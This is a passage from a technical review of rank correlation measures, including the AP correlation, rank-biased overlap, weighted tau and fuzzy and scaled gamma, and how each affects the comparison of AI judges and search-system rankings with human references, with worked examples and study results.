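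- A fixed bonus for one system's translations: PDP and pooled Pearson again fell less than the other two.
- A random shift of all the scores in a segment: only pooled Pearson fell, because the order and differences within each segment stayed the same.
- One extreme score: PDP and pooled Pearson fell most.

Dilanni and Deutsch see PDP's stability under a fixed bonus as an advantage, because system-level measures exist to detect this kind of favouritism. But someone who uses only PDP could more easily miss that a metric favours one system.

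PDP's main weakness is its sensitivity to outliers. Its formula uses squares and products of score differences, so one wildly wrong score can outweigh many accurate ones. Under acc_eq, a single score can affect only the pairs it belongs to, however extreme it is. Dilanni and Deutsch consider sensitivity to outliers less worrying than sensitivity to random noise, because analysts can often spot outliers and limit extreme scores. But the choice of limit can change the ranking, so a study should report PDP with and without the limit.

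### What using score sizes assumes

PDP is only meaningful if a difference of a given size means the same thing everywhere on the scale. Suppose people give four translations of a segment scores of 0, −1, −5 and −25, and a metric gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1. Both put the translations in the same order, so tau is 1, but PDP is only 0.87 because the metric's scores are evenly spaced and the human scores are not. If the contest organisers had set the largest penalty at 10 instead of 25, PDP would be 0.97 for the same translations and metric scores, while tau would still be 1.

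PDP therefore depends on the penalties the organisers choose. If they have good reasons to count one failed translation as equal to 25 minor errors, PDP uses that information and tau discards it. If they chose the number mainly for convenience, PDP relies on precision that the number doesn't have. The same question applies to scores from AI judges, since a step from 9 to 10 may not mean the same as a step from 4 to 5.

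Tie calibration relies on a weaker version of this assumption. A difference equal to the threshold must mean the same thing throughout the metric's scale, but the size of larger differences has no effect. Deutsch and colleagues also tried thresholds based on relative differences and found little change in the results.

PDP also assumes that all raters spread their scores to a similar extent. If one rater gives much larger penalties than the others, the segments that rater scored will influence the result more. Calculating Pearson's correlation separately for each segment removes this effect by putting every segment on the same scale, but this rescaling also gives a lot of weight to a trivial error in an otherwise perfect segment.

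## Measures that give more weight to the top of a ranking

Tau and rho give an evaluator the same value whether it swaps the two best models or the two worst. A buyer who wants one good model cares only about the first mistake, which top-weighted measures penalise more. The best known are the AP correlation (tau_AP) and rank-biased overlap, and there are several weighted versions of tau. The choice among these measures can change which evaluator scores better, and their values depend heavily on the first few places, where models are often hardest to separate.

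### Errors that tau hides

Most of these measures come from research on search engines. *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval* (Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson, 2008) gives an example with eight search systems, numbered from best to worst. One evaluator ranks them 4, 3, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 and another ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 7, 5, 6. Each reverses five pairs, so tau is 0.64 for both, but only the second puts the top four in the correct order.

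They found the same problem in data from TREC, a long-running contest for search systems. TREC assessors label which documents are relevant to each search topic, and these labels determine every system's score. Labelling is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to rank the systems with fewer labels. Yilmaz and colleagues compared the official ranking at the eighth TREC with rankings based on only the first document, or the first six, that each system returned per topic:

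| Documents labelled from each system | Tau, all systems | Tau, ten best | Tau, ten worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First one | 0.73 | −0.38 | 0.96 |
| First six | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.91 |

With one document per system, the ten best systems were ranked in nearly reverse order. Even with six documents per system, the order of the ten best was almost random, although tau for the whole ranking was 0.90.

### The AP correlation

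Tau_AP takes its name from average precision, a measure of search quality that rewards a system for putting relevant documents early. The calculation goes through the evaluator's ranking from second place down:

1. For each model, find the share of the models above it that the reference also puts above it.
2. Average these shares over all models except the one in first place.
3. Double the average and subtract 1.

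With $n$ models, and $C(i)$ for the number of models correctly above the one in place $i$,

$$\tau_{AP} = \frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}\frac{C(i)}{i-1} - 1$$

Suppose an evaluator swaps the top two of eight models. The only model above second place should be below it, so the share of models correctly ranked above second place is 0. The share is 1 for each of the six lower places. The average is 6/7, which gives a tau_AP of 0.71. If the evaluator swaps the bottom two instead, six of the seven models above last place are correctly ranked above it. The share for last place is 6/7, the average across all seven places is 0.98 and tau_AP is 0.96. Tau is 0.93 in both cases.

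Swapping places $k$ and $k+1$ lowers tau_AP by $2/((n-1)k)$, so swapping second and third place lowers it half as much as swapping first and second, and the penalty falls more slowly after that. With eight models, swapping fourth and fifth place lowers tau_AP and tau by the same amount. The two evaluators in the example above both have a tau of 0.64, but their tau_AP values are 0.24 and 0.77.

Tau_AP is easiest to interpret alongside tau. Yilmaz and colleagues prove that the two are equal on average if errors are equally likely throughout the ranking. On average, tau_AP is lower than tau if errors are more common towards the top, and higher if they are more common towards the bottom. With one labelled document per system, tau was 0.73 and tau_AP was 0.61. When Yilmaz and colleagues reversed both rankings, tau stayed the same and tau_AP rose to 0.76.

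In another case, from the seventh TREC, the labels covered only documents that one search run had found. Tau with the official ranking was high, at 0.95, but tau_AP was 0.86. The system that came first with these labels was eleventh in the official ranking.

### Missing the best model or promoting the worst

Tau_AP isn't symmetric. Exchanging the evaluator's ranking and the reference usually changes the value, sometimes by a lot. If an evaluator puts the best of eight models last and keeps the others in order, only the share for the last-place model is wrong, and tau_AP is 0.71. It is also 0.71 if the best model falls only to second place, or to any other place, as long as the others stay in order. If the evaluator instead puts the worst model first, that model is wrongly above every other model, and tau_AP is only 0.26. Tau is 0.50 whether the best model is put last or the worst is put first.

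This makes sense for someone who will use the evaluator's first choice, because that person gets the second-best model in the first case and the worst in the second. It makes less sense for a researcher who wants to know whether an evaluator recognises the best model, since tau_AP hardly penalises missing it. Swapping the two rankings swaps the values, so missing the best model then gives 0.26.

The choice of which ranking to use as the reference can also change which judge scores higher. Judge A, from the earlier comparison of tau and rho, moves the best of eight models to fourth place, and judge B swaps first with second, third with fourth, and so on. With the human panel's ranking as the reference, tau_AP is 0.71 for judge A and 0.52 for judge B. With each judge's ranking as the reference instead, it is 0.48 for judge A and still 0.52 for judge B.

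When neither ranking is a natural reference, for example when comparing two benchmarks, Yilmaz and colleagues suggest computing tau_AP with each ranking as the reference in turn and averaging the two values. Researchers who report tau_AP should state which ranking they used as the reference, or that they averaged.

### Rank-biased overlap

Tau_AP compares only the models that appear in both rankings. Leaderboards often share only some of their models, and many publish only the top ten or twenty. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010) proposed rank-biased overlap (RBO) for such lists in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*.

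RBO doesn't count pairs. At each depth $d$, it takes the first $d$ items of both lists and finds the share $A_d$ that they have in common. It then averages these shares, with weights that shrink by a factor $p$ at each step:

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1} A_d$$

RBO's weights correspond to a simple model in which a reader starts at the top of both lists and, after each place, continues to the next with probability $p$. RBO is the expected agreement between the lists at the depth where the reader stops. The average stopping depth is $1/(1-p)$ places.

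| $p$ | Average depth | Share of weight on first place | Share of weight on first five places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 52% | 94% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 40% | 86% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 26% | 67% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 16% | 48% |

First place carries so much weight because the item there counts at every depth, not just the first.

Suppose one leaderboard lists the models W, X, Y, Z and another lists X, W, V, Y. The first places differ, so the agreement at depth 1 is 0. At depth 2 both lists contain W and X, so the agreement is 1. It is 2/3 at depth 3 and 3/4 at depth 4. With $p = 0.7$, these four depths contribute 0.39 to RBO. The rest depends on models further down that neither leaderboard shows. RBO would be 0.49 if the lists had no more models in common and 0.63 if they agreed as much as possible from there on. Assuming the agreement stays at 3/4 gives 0.57, and studies usually report this extrapolated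 value.

RBO ranges from 0 to 1, but unlike a correlation, it has no fixed value for reversed or unrelated rankings. Two lists that rank the same eight models in opposite orders agree completely from depth 8 on, because both contain all eight by that point. With $p = 0.9$, RBO is 0.59 for this reversal and averages 0.71 for two random orders. With $p = 0.7$, the values are 0.18 and 0.39. For long lists of $n$ models, the average for random orders is about $1/((1-p)n)$, which is close to zero. An RBO of 0.6 can therefore be below the average for random orders or far above it, depending on $p$ and the number of models.

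*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) used RBO to compare AI judges' rankings of texts with human ones, assuming that people would probably put the best texts in their top five. It chose $p$ so that those five places carried about 86 per cent of the weight, and noted that RBO has no standard ranges for interpretation. The maximum depth in that study was 13 texts, and two random orderings of the same 13 texts would have an average RBO of roughly a third. Reporting this baseline with the result would make RBO much easier to interpret.

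### Ties in rank-biased overlap

RBO also needs a rule for ties. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, describe three versions, which differ in what a tie means:

- RBO-w, from Webber and colleagues' original paper, treats tied items as really sharing a place, the highest one their group occupies.
- RBO-a treats the order of tied items as unknown, and gives the average RBO over every way of breaking the ties.
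- RBO-b also treats the order as unknown, but corrects for the information lost, so that a ranking with ties still scores 1 against itself.

Suppose the reference ranks X first and Y second, and an evaluator ties them for first. At depth 1, the agreement is 0.67 under RBO-w, 0.50 under RBO-a and 0.71 under RBO-b. RBO-a and RBO-b resemble tau-a and tau-b, and *The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation* (2017) gives the two corresponding versions of tau_AP.

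The treatment of ties often affects the RBO score. Corsi and Urbano compared 9,256 pairs of search rankings with ties from TREC. With $p = 0.9$, ordinary RBO with ties broken at random differed from RBO-w by more than 0.01 in about 13 per cent of cases, and by more than 0.1 in 4 per cent. In simulated rankings with more ties, the difference exceeded 0.01 in about three quarters of cases. Corsi and Urbano advise against breaking ties by a fixed rule such as alphabetical order, because this puts tied items in the same order in both lists and inflates the measured agreement.

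### Weighted tau and position weights

Tau itself can be weighted. Shieh's version, as Henzgen and Hüllermeier present it, gives each pair of places in the reference ranking its own weight:

$$\tau_w = \frac{W_C - W_D}{W}$$

$W_C$ is the total weight of the concordant pairs, $W_D$ is the total weight of the discordant pairs, and $W$ is the total weight of all pairs. Shieh gives each place in the ranking a weight and multiplies the weights of a pair's two places to get the pair's weight, which avoids having to choose a weight for every pair.

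Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, argues for adding the weights of the two places in a pair rather than multiplying them. Suppose eight models are ranked and the places have weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Multiplying gives the pair of first and eighth place a weight of 1/8, a quarter of the weight for first and second place. Putting the best and worst models in the wrong order would then be penalized less than putting the best and second best in the wrong order. Adding gives the two pairs weights of 1.125 and 1.5, so both errors count heavily. Vigna's measure handles ties in the same way as tau-b. When there is no reference ranking, it weights by each ranking in turn and averages the results.

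Kumar and Vassilvitskii put the weights between places. Moving an item between places $i$ and $i+1$ costs $\delta_i$, and a longer move costs the sum of the steps. Write $\bar{p}_i$ for item $i$'s average cost per place moved, or 1 if the item doesn't move. The distance between the rankings is then

$$K_\delta = \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{discordant}} \bar{p}_i\,\bar{p}_j$$

If every $\delta$ is 1, this is the number of discordant pairs. The weights don't have to decrease from top to bottom. A team that will shortlist three models can put a high weight on the step between third and fourth place. But the formula multiplies the weights of both items, so a swap across a step with weight 3 counts nine times as much as one across a step with weight 1. Henzgen and Hüllermeier's own measure, scaled gamma, also puts weights on the steps between places, but uses them to decide to what degree a pair counts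 as a tie.

The table compares the main measures on the same errors, each in a ranking of eight models. Tau_AP uses the human ranking as the reference, and weighted tau is Vigna's version, averaged over both rankings.

| | Top two swapped | Bottom two swapped | Best model last | Worst model first | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.79** | 0.71 |
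| Tau_AP | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.26 | **0.71** | 0.52 |
| Tau_AP, averaged | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.49 | **0.60** | 0.52 |
| Weighted tau | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.65 | **0.71** |
| RBO, $p = 0.7$ | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.55 | **0.63** |
| RBO, $p = 0.9$ | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.83 | **0.85** |

All the top-weighted measures penalise a swap at the top more than one at the bottom, but they differ on which judge scores higher. Weighted tau and RBO give judge B the higher score because its top two are the panel's top two in reverse order. Tau_AP gives judge A the higher score because only one model, the one judge A moved down to fourth, has models above it that the panel ranked below it. Knowing only that a study used a top-weighted measure is therefore not enough to predict its result.

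### Search systems ranked with AI-made labels

The most direct test of top-weighted measures on an AI evaluator comes from search. Language models can label documents as relevant far more cheaply than people can, and *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) reports that earlier studies typically found a tau above 0.85 between rankings of search systems based on human labels and those based on AI labels. In *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025) tested whether this agreement holds among the best systems.

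Otero and colleagues used five years of TREC's Deep Learning track, with between 35 and 100 systems a year. People had labelled documents for 43 to 82 topics each year, and GPT-4 had labelled documents for another 146 to 618. They ranked the systems once with each set of labels and compared the rankings. They scored the systems by average precision and by NDCG. Both give more credit for relevant documents near the top, but NDCG can use several grades of relevance. For RBO they set $p$ to 0.7, to focus on the first three or four systems.

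| Year | Systems | Average precision: tau / tau_AP / RBO | NDCG: tau / tau_AP / RBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 36 | 0.62 / 0.49 / 0.11 | 0.80 / 0.79 / 0.93 |
| 2020 | 59 | 0.85 / 0.70 / 0.43 | 0.90 / 0.84 / 0.54 |
| 2021 | 63 | 0.80 / 0.72 / 0.52 | 0.87 / 0.85 / 0.97 |
| 2022 | 100 | 0.75 / 0.63 / 0.51 | 0.85 / 0.77 / 0.58 |
| 2023 | 35 | 0.79 / 0.66 / 0.33 | 0.88 / 0.83 / 0.69 |

Otero and colleagues conclude that AI-made labels can't identify the best systems, and that agreement falls as a measure gives more weight to the top of the ranking. The results for average precision support this. Tau_AP is 0.08 to 0.15 lower than tau, and the RBO of 0.11 in 2019 is barely above the 0.09 expected from random orders.

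The results for NDCG are much less clear. Tau_AP is below tau by only 0.01 to 0.08, and RBO is 0.93 in 2019 and 0.97 in 2021, so in those years the two sets of labels nearly agreed on the leading systems. An RBO below tau does not mean that agreement is worse at the top, because the two measures are on different scales. With $p = 0.7$, swapping only the top two systems lowers RBO to 0.70. Moving the best system to fourth place and changing nothing else lowers it to 0.55, about the value for 2020. Whether that is a serious or a trivial error depends on how far the best system was ahead of the next three.

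The human and AI labels also covered entirely different topics, so some of the disagreement must come from systems that did better on one set of topics than on the other. Two groups of people labelling different topics would have disagreed somewhat too, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

This also affects its results on statistical significance. Otero and colleagues took pairs of systems that human labels did not separate significantly. AI labels did separate between 36 and 67 per cent of these pairs for NDCG, even with equal numbers of topics. They call these false positives, but some may be real differences that the human labels missed, because a real difference can easily be significant on one sample of topics and not on another.

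Individual systems can move a long way even when tau over the whole list is high, and this matters to the teams that built them. In 2020, 78 per cent of the systems changed place under NDCG and 83 per cent under average precision, and over the five years a few moved by more than 40 places.

### Are the errors at the top systematic?

*Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) gives a reason to expect errors in ranking the best systems in particular. When an LLM labels the documents, scores measure how closely a system matches those labels, so no system can score better than the LLM. A system loses points for finding relevant documents that the LLM doesn't recognise.

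Soboroff had seen a version of this in 2001, when he labelled documents at random from those the TREC systems had returned. The best systems then looked like the worst. Aslam and Savell later explained that random labels favoured systems that returned the same documents as many others, because at the eighth TREC an average of 11 systems had found each relevant document and only three had found each irrelevant one. The best systems scored poorly because they found documents that others missed. An AI model's labels are much better than random ones, but the argument about the ceiling still applies whenever a system is better than the labeller.

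*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) treats it as an open question whether AI judges can reliably distinguish between strong systems whose differences are small but meaningful. It also warns that a high overall correlation is easier to reach when the comparison includes many systems of very different quality.

Better instructions may remove some of the errors. People who label documents for TREC traditionally receive a description of what the searcher wants and what counts as relevant, while AI labellers often get only the search query. Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (*Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*, 2026) had language models write the missing descriptions and label documents with and without them. Without a description, the models marked many more documents as relevant and agreed less with human labellers. The tests included the Deep Learning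 tracks of 2019 and 2020, which use short web queries, so the labels in Otero and colleagues' study might have had the same weakness.

Recent studies mostly still use the unweighted coefficients. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) compares system rankings by tau. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of search in Brazilian Portuguese, uses tau and rho. It reports a tau of 0.79 to 0.87 for AI labellers when systems are scored by the share of relevant documents among their first ten. These values do not answer Otero and colleagues' question about the best systems. Studies could also report tau_AP, which is computed from the same two rankings.

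### The case against top weighting

The choice of weights can determine the result. Vigna compared two rankings of about four million Wikipedia pages, one by the number of links to each page and one by PageRank, which also accounts for the importance of the linking pages. The top 20 lists were nearly the same, but tau was only 0.75 because of noise among millions of obscure pages. Weights that fall with the logarithm of the rank gave 0.76, weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on gave 0.95, and weights that fall with the square of the rank gave 1.00. Vigna prefers the weights that gave 0.95 because that value matches the impression from the top of the lists. This is reasonable, but it requires judging how similar the rankings are before choosing the weights.

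Other measures have a parameter that sets how much weight the top places get. *Top-Rank-Focused Adaptive Vote Collection for the Evaluation of Domain-Specific Semantic Models* (2020) defines versions of rho and tau with weights of $1/(i+n_0)^2$ for place $i$. In a long list, first place gets 61 per cent of the total weight if $n_0$ is 0 and 39 per cent if it is 1. The user has to set $n_0$ according to how much first place matters for the task. This should be done before the comparison, because someone who sets $n_0$ after seeing the results can often pick the winner.

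Top weighting can also make a result noisier, though not always. For two unrelated rankings of eight models, the standard deviation of tau_AP is 0.29, the same as for tau. The standard deviations differ for good evaluators, whose remaining errors are mostly swaps between neighbours. Suppose eight models form four pairs of neighbours, each too close to call, and the evaluator orders each pair at random but gets everything else right. The standard deviation is then 0.07 for tau and 0.15 for both tau_AP and RBO with $p = 0.7$. The order of the top pair alone accounts for 85 per cent of the variance of tau_AP and 97 per cent of that of RBO. *Semantic Stability in Social Tagging Streams* (2013) also warns that RBO fluctuates more when $p$ is small.

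The leading models are often too close to rank reliably. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) ranked 21 AI judges on three benchmarks by their chance-corrected agreement with the reference answers. On RewardBench, the scores spanned 28.1 percentage points, but the top seven judges were within 2.7 points of each other. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were in the top three on all three benchmarks. A top-weighted comparison of two such rankings would depend mostly on differences that might disappear with a new set of questions.

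The usual argument for top weighting also doesn't account for how much a user loses when the evaluator ranks the second-best model first. The loss is small if the top two models are almost equally good and large if the best is far ahead, but swapping them lowers RBO with $p = 0.7$ from 1 to 0.70 in both cases. For someone who will use only the evaluator's first choice, a more direct measure is the difference in reference score between that choice and the best model.

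## Fuzzy rank correlation: pairs that count in part

Fuzzy rank correlation lets a pair count in part. A pair is fully concordant or discordant if its two scores are far apart, but counts for less if they are close, as if partly tied. Fuzzy gamma applies this idea to scores, with a tolerance that the user sets. Scaled gamma applies it to places in a ranking, which gives another way to weight the top more heavily. Both have a clear mathematical basis, but the tolerance or the weights can decide the result, and people who evaluate AI rarely use either.

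### Degrees of equality

Bodenhofer and Klawonn (2008), in *Robust Rank Correlation Coefficients on the Basis of Fuzzy Orderings*, replace the sharp edge of a fixed tie threshold with a gradual change. With a tolerance $r$, two scores $x$ and $y$ are equal to the degree

$$\text{Eq}(x,y) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|x-y|}{r}\right)$$

If the tolerance is 0.05, scores of 0.801 and 0.800 are equal to the degree 0.98, and scores of 0.84 and 0.80 to the degree 0.2. Scores that differ by 0.05 or more are not equal at all. What is left over is the degree to which one score is smaller than the other:

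$$\text{Less}(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 - \text{Eq}(x,y) & \text{if } x < y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

So 0.80 is less than 0.84 to degree 0.8. This relation is called a strict fuzzy order. For any two scores, the degree to which they are equal and the degree to which one is less than the other add up to 1.

Whether a pair is concordant depends on both rankings, so the calculation has to combine two degrees, one from each. A t-norm does this. It is a graded version of "and": it gives the same result whichever degree comes first, never falls when a degree rises, and leaves a degree unchanged when the other is 1. Three t-norms are common:

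| t-norm | Formula | Result for 0.7 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | $\min(a,b)$ | 0.5 |
| Product | $a \times b$ | 0.35 |
| Łukasiewicz | $\max(0,\, a+b-1)$ | 0.2 |

T-norms also appear in the definition of a fuzzy equivalence, the general name for a relation like Eq. Every score must be fully equal to itself, the order of the two scores must not matter, and equality must carry over from neighbour to neighbour:

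$$\top(\text{Eq}(x,y),\, \text{Eq}(y,z)) \le \text{Eq}(x,z)$$

where $\top$ is the t-norm. Ties from a fixed threshold can violate the last condition, as in the earlier example with scores of 1, 2 and 3. With Eq and a tolerance of 2, neighbouring scores in that example are equal to the degree 0.5 and the outer two to the degree 0. The Łukasiewicz t-norm turns 0.5 and 0.5 into 0, so the condition holds. The product would give 0.25, so Eq is a fuzzy equivalence for the Łukasiewicz t-norm but not for the product. Bodenhofer and Klawonn also give an exponential version, $\exp(-|x-y|/r)$, which does satisfy the condition for the product.

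### Fuzzy gamma

Each pair gets a weight, which is the t-norm of the degrees to which the two rankings separate its items. Adding up the weights of the concordant pairs gives $\tilde C$, and adding up those of the discordant pairs gives $\tilde D$. Fuzzy gamma is then

$$\tilde\gamma = \frac{\tilde C - \tilde D}{\tilde C + \tilde D}$$

If every degree is 0 or 1, this is Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which leaves out tied pairs. The degrees are all 0 or 1 whenever the tolerance is no larger than the smallest difference between two unequal scores.

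Suppose people and an AI judge score four models:

| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wins in a human vote | 64% | 56% | 55% | 38% |
| AI judge's average mark | 8.1 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 6.0 |

The judge reverses X and Y and gets the other five pairs right, so gamma is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Now take a tolerance of 5 percentage points for the vote and 1 mark for the judge, with the minimum as the t-norm:

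| Pair | Degree in the vote | Degree in the marks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, X | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 concordant |
| W, Y | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 concordant |
| W, Z | 1 | 1 | 1 concordant |
| X, Y | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 discordant |
| X, Z | 1 | 1 | 1 concordant |
| Y, Z | 1 | 1 | 1 concordant |

The concordant weights add up to 4.2 and the discordant weight is 0.2, so fuzzy gamma is 4.0/4.4 = 0.91. The judge's only mistake is on two models that people could hardly tell apart, so it now lowers the score only a little.

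Other tolerances and t-norms give other values:

| Tolerances (vote / marks) | Minimum | Product | Łukasiewicz | Total weight with minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point / 0.2 marks | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 6 of 6 |
| 5 points / 1 mark | 0.91 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 4.4 of 6 |
| 20 points / 2 marks | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.15 of 6 |

With the widest tolerances, the three pairs that include Z carry 79 per cent of the weight, so the value of 0.97 mostly reflects agreement that Z is the worst model. That is probably not what the comparison was meant to find out.

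### How noise affects tied data

Bodenhofer and Klawonn developed the measure because even a tiny amount of noise can ruin a rank correlation when the true values contain many ties. They drew 100 random points on a curve that rises, stays flat over a wide middle section and rises again. They then added noise to the heights, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | No noise | Standard deviation 0.001 | Standard deviation 0.01 |
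|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Tau-b | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Rho | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

Noise too small to see on a plot reduced gamma from 1.00 to 0.39, and ten times as much noise made little further difference. The tau-b of 0.64 without noise implies that about 59 per cent of the pairs were tied. Any noise, however small, orders these pairs at random and gets about half of them wrong, so gamma should fall to roughly 0.41.

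Bodenhofer and Klawonn tried six versions of fuzzy gamma, with tolerances of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5 and with linear or exponential degrees. Noise affected all six less than it affected the ordinary coefficients, and larger tolerances removed more of its effect. But a large tolerance can also hide a real error. In a second test, the left part of the curve fell slightly instead of rising. The versions with a tolerance of 0.05 gave clearly lower values, while those with larger tolerances detected the fall less well. Bodenhofer and Klawonn left open how to choose the tolerance.

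### When the correction works

*A Formal and Empirical Analysis of the Fuzzy Gamma Rank Correlation Coefficient* (Ruiz and Hüllermeier, 2012) explains why fuzzy gamma can correct for noise and when it will overcorrect. Suppose 60 of 100 pairs are truly concordant, 10 are discordant and 30 are tied. Gamma is 50/70 = 0.71. If noise then breaks the ties evenly, there are 75 concordant and 25 discordant pairs, and gamma falls to 0.50.

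If fuzzy gamma took 40 per cent of the weight from both kinds of pair, the result would still be 0.50. To raise it, fuzzy gamma has to take a larger share from the discordant pairs. Removing 20 per cent of the concordant weight and 60 per cent of the discordant weight leaves 60 concordant and 10 discordant, which restores the 0.71. Ruiz and Hüllermeier argue that the correction will usually go in this direction when the correlation is positive, because discordant pairs then tend to be closer together than concordant ones. But the correction may be too large or too small. If it removes 80 per cent of the discordant weight and still 20 per cent of the concordant weight, fuzzy gamma is 0.85. And if the data had no noise or ties, any correction is an error that moves the result away from zero.

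They tested this on measurements of 150 iris flowers with added noise. For two strongly related measurements, with a gamma of 0.84, fuzzy gamma came closer to the original value than ordinary gamma did, and the best tolerance grew with the noise. For two weakly related measurements, with a gamma of −0.16, fuzzy gamma moved further from zero than it should have, and larger tolerances made this worse. The best tolerance also depended on the t-norm. In one noisy version of the strongly related data, it was about 0.1 with the Łukasiewicz t-norm and about 0.05 with the product t-norm.

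The researchers could find the best tolerance because they knew the correlation before they added the noise, but someone comparing an AI judge with people doesn't know the noise-free correlation. Choosing the tolerance that gives the highest value doesn't solve this, because a wider tolerance tends to raise the value for any judge that is right more often than wrong.

Ruiz and Hüllermeier also show which formal properties survive. Like gamma, fuzzy gamma lies between −1 and 1 and is symmetric, and it approaches gamma as the tolerance shrinks to zero. Unlike gamma, it depends on the scores as well as their order. Neither measure gives a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Suppose three evaluators score three outputs:

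| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluator | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Second evaluator | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Third evaluator | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The second evaluator has a gamma of 1 with each of the others, but the first and third have a gamma of 0 with each other, because each comparison leaves out different tied pairs. Fuzzy gamma gives the same values for any tolerance up to 1. With either measure, two judges that each score 1 against a human reference may not agree with each other.

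A very large tolerance can also let one extreme score dominate. With the minimum as the t-norm, each pair then counts in proportion to the smaller of its two score differences. In Ruiz and Hüllermeier's example, two rankings agree perfectly on all items but one, which is extremely high in one ranking and extremely low in the other. With 20 items in agreement, gamma is 0.81 however extreme the last one is, but fuzzy gamma approaches −1 as the outlier moves further away, provided the tolerance is large enough to cover it. A moderate tolerance prevents this by capping each pair's weight at 1.

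### Choosing a tolerance

A tolerance can also reflect how precisely a team needs to read the scores. Ruiz and Hüllermeier imagine sorting scores into bands of equal width, with the first band placed at random. If the bands are 1 mark wide, two marks that differ by 0.7 fall into different bands with probability 0.7. Fuzzy gamma with a tolerance of 1 separates them to exactly the same degree. Averaging ordinary gamma over all positions of the bands gives approximately fuzzy gamma with the product t-norm, and in their experiments the two were close when the tolerance equalled the band width. A team that needs only whole marks could therefore set the judge's tolerance at 1.

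An analyst who knows how much scores vary can also base the degree of separation on the probability that the observed order is the true one. Soft pairwise accuracy is similar but takes its probabilities from significance tests. Running an AI judge several times is often an easy way to measure its variation, but it doesn't reveal a consistent bias.

The standard software does neither of these by default. *Robust Rank Correlation Coefficient and Test* (Krone and Bodenhofer, 2025), the manual for an R implementation, gives the default tolerance as 10 per cent of the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the scores. In the example with four models, this is 0.7 percentage points for the vote and 0.07 marks for the judge. Every pair then counts in full, and the result is ordinary gamma, 0.67. The default also depends on which models are included, since a wider spread of scores gives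 a wider tolerance even if the noise stays the same.

*RoCoCo* (Bodenhofer and Krone, 2018), an earlier guide to the same software, reports values from 0.63 to 0.76 for one set of 15 noisy points, depending on the settings. Changing the t-norm from minimum to product moves one result only from 0.650 to 0.651, and Bodenhofer and Krone call the choice of t-norm "not particularly critical". In the example above, which has only six pairs, the same change moved fuzzy gamma from 0.91 to 0.98.

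Fuzzy gamma depends on the scores, so standard significance tables don't apply. *Testing noisy numerical data for monotonic association* (Bodenhofer, Krone and Klawonn, 2013) provides a statistical test for the measure. The software shuffles one set of scores, 1,000 times by default, and compares the real result with the results from the shuffled scores. With ten items or fewer, it can try every possible order.

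### Scaled gamma: weights between places

Scaled gamma applies partial ties to rank positions. In the version from Henzgen and Hüllermeier's *Weighting by Tying*, the user chooses a weight from 0 to 1 for each step between neighbouring places. A weight of 1 separates the two places fully, and a weight of 0 makes them count as the same place. The separation between places further apart is the sum of the weights of the steps between them, capped at 1. The rest of the calculation is the same as for fuzzy gamma.

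Take four models, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.2 from top to bottom. First place is fully separated from all the others. Second and third place are separated to the degree 0.5, second and fourth to the degree 0.7, and third and fourth to the degree 0.2. If the reference order is W, X, Y, Z and an evaluator swaps the top two, the product t-norm gives:

| Pair | Places in the reference | Places given by the evaluator | Weight |
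|---|---|---|---|
| W, X | 1 and 2 | 2 and 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 discordant |
| W, Y | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 concordant |
| W, Z | 1 and 4 | 2 and 4 | 1 × 0.7 = 0.7 concordant |
| X, Y | 2 and 3 | 1 and 3 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 concordant |
| X, Z | 2 and 4 | 1 and 4 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 concordant |
| Y, Z | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 concordant |

Scaled gamma is (2.44 − 1)/(2.44 + 1) = 0.42. If the evaluator swaps the bottom two instead, the only discordant pair has a weight of 0.04, so scaled gamma is 0.98. Ordinary gamma is 0.67 in both cases. The AP correlation, whose weights are fixed, is 0.33 in the first case and 0.78 in the second.

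The t-norm matters more here:

| | Gamma | Scaled gamma, product | Scaled gamma, minimum | Scaled gamma, Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top two swapped | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Middle two swapped | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Bottom two swapped | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

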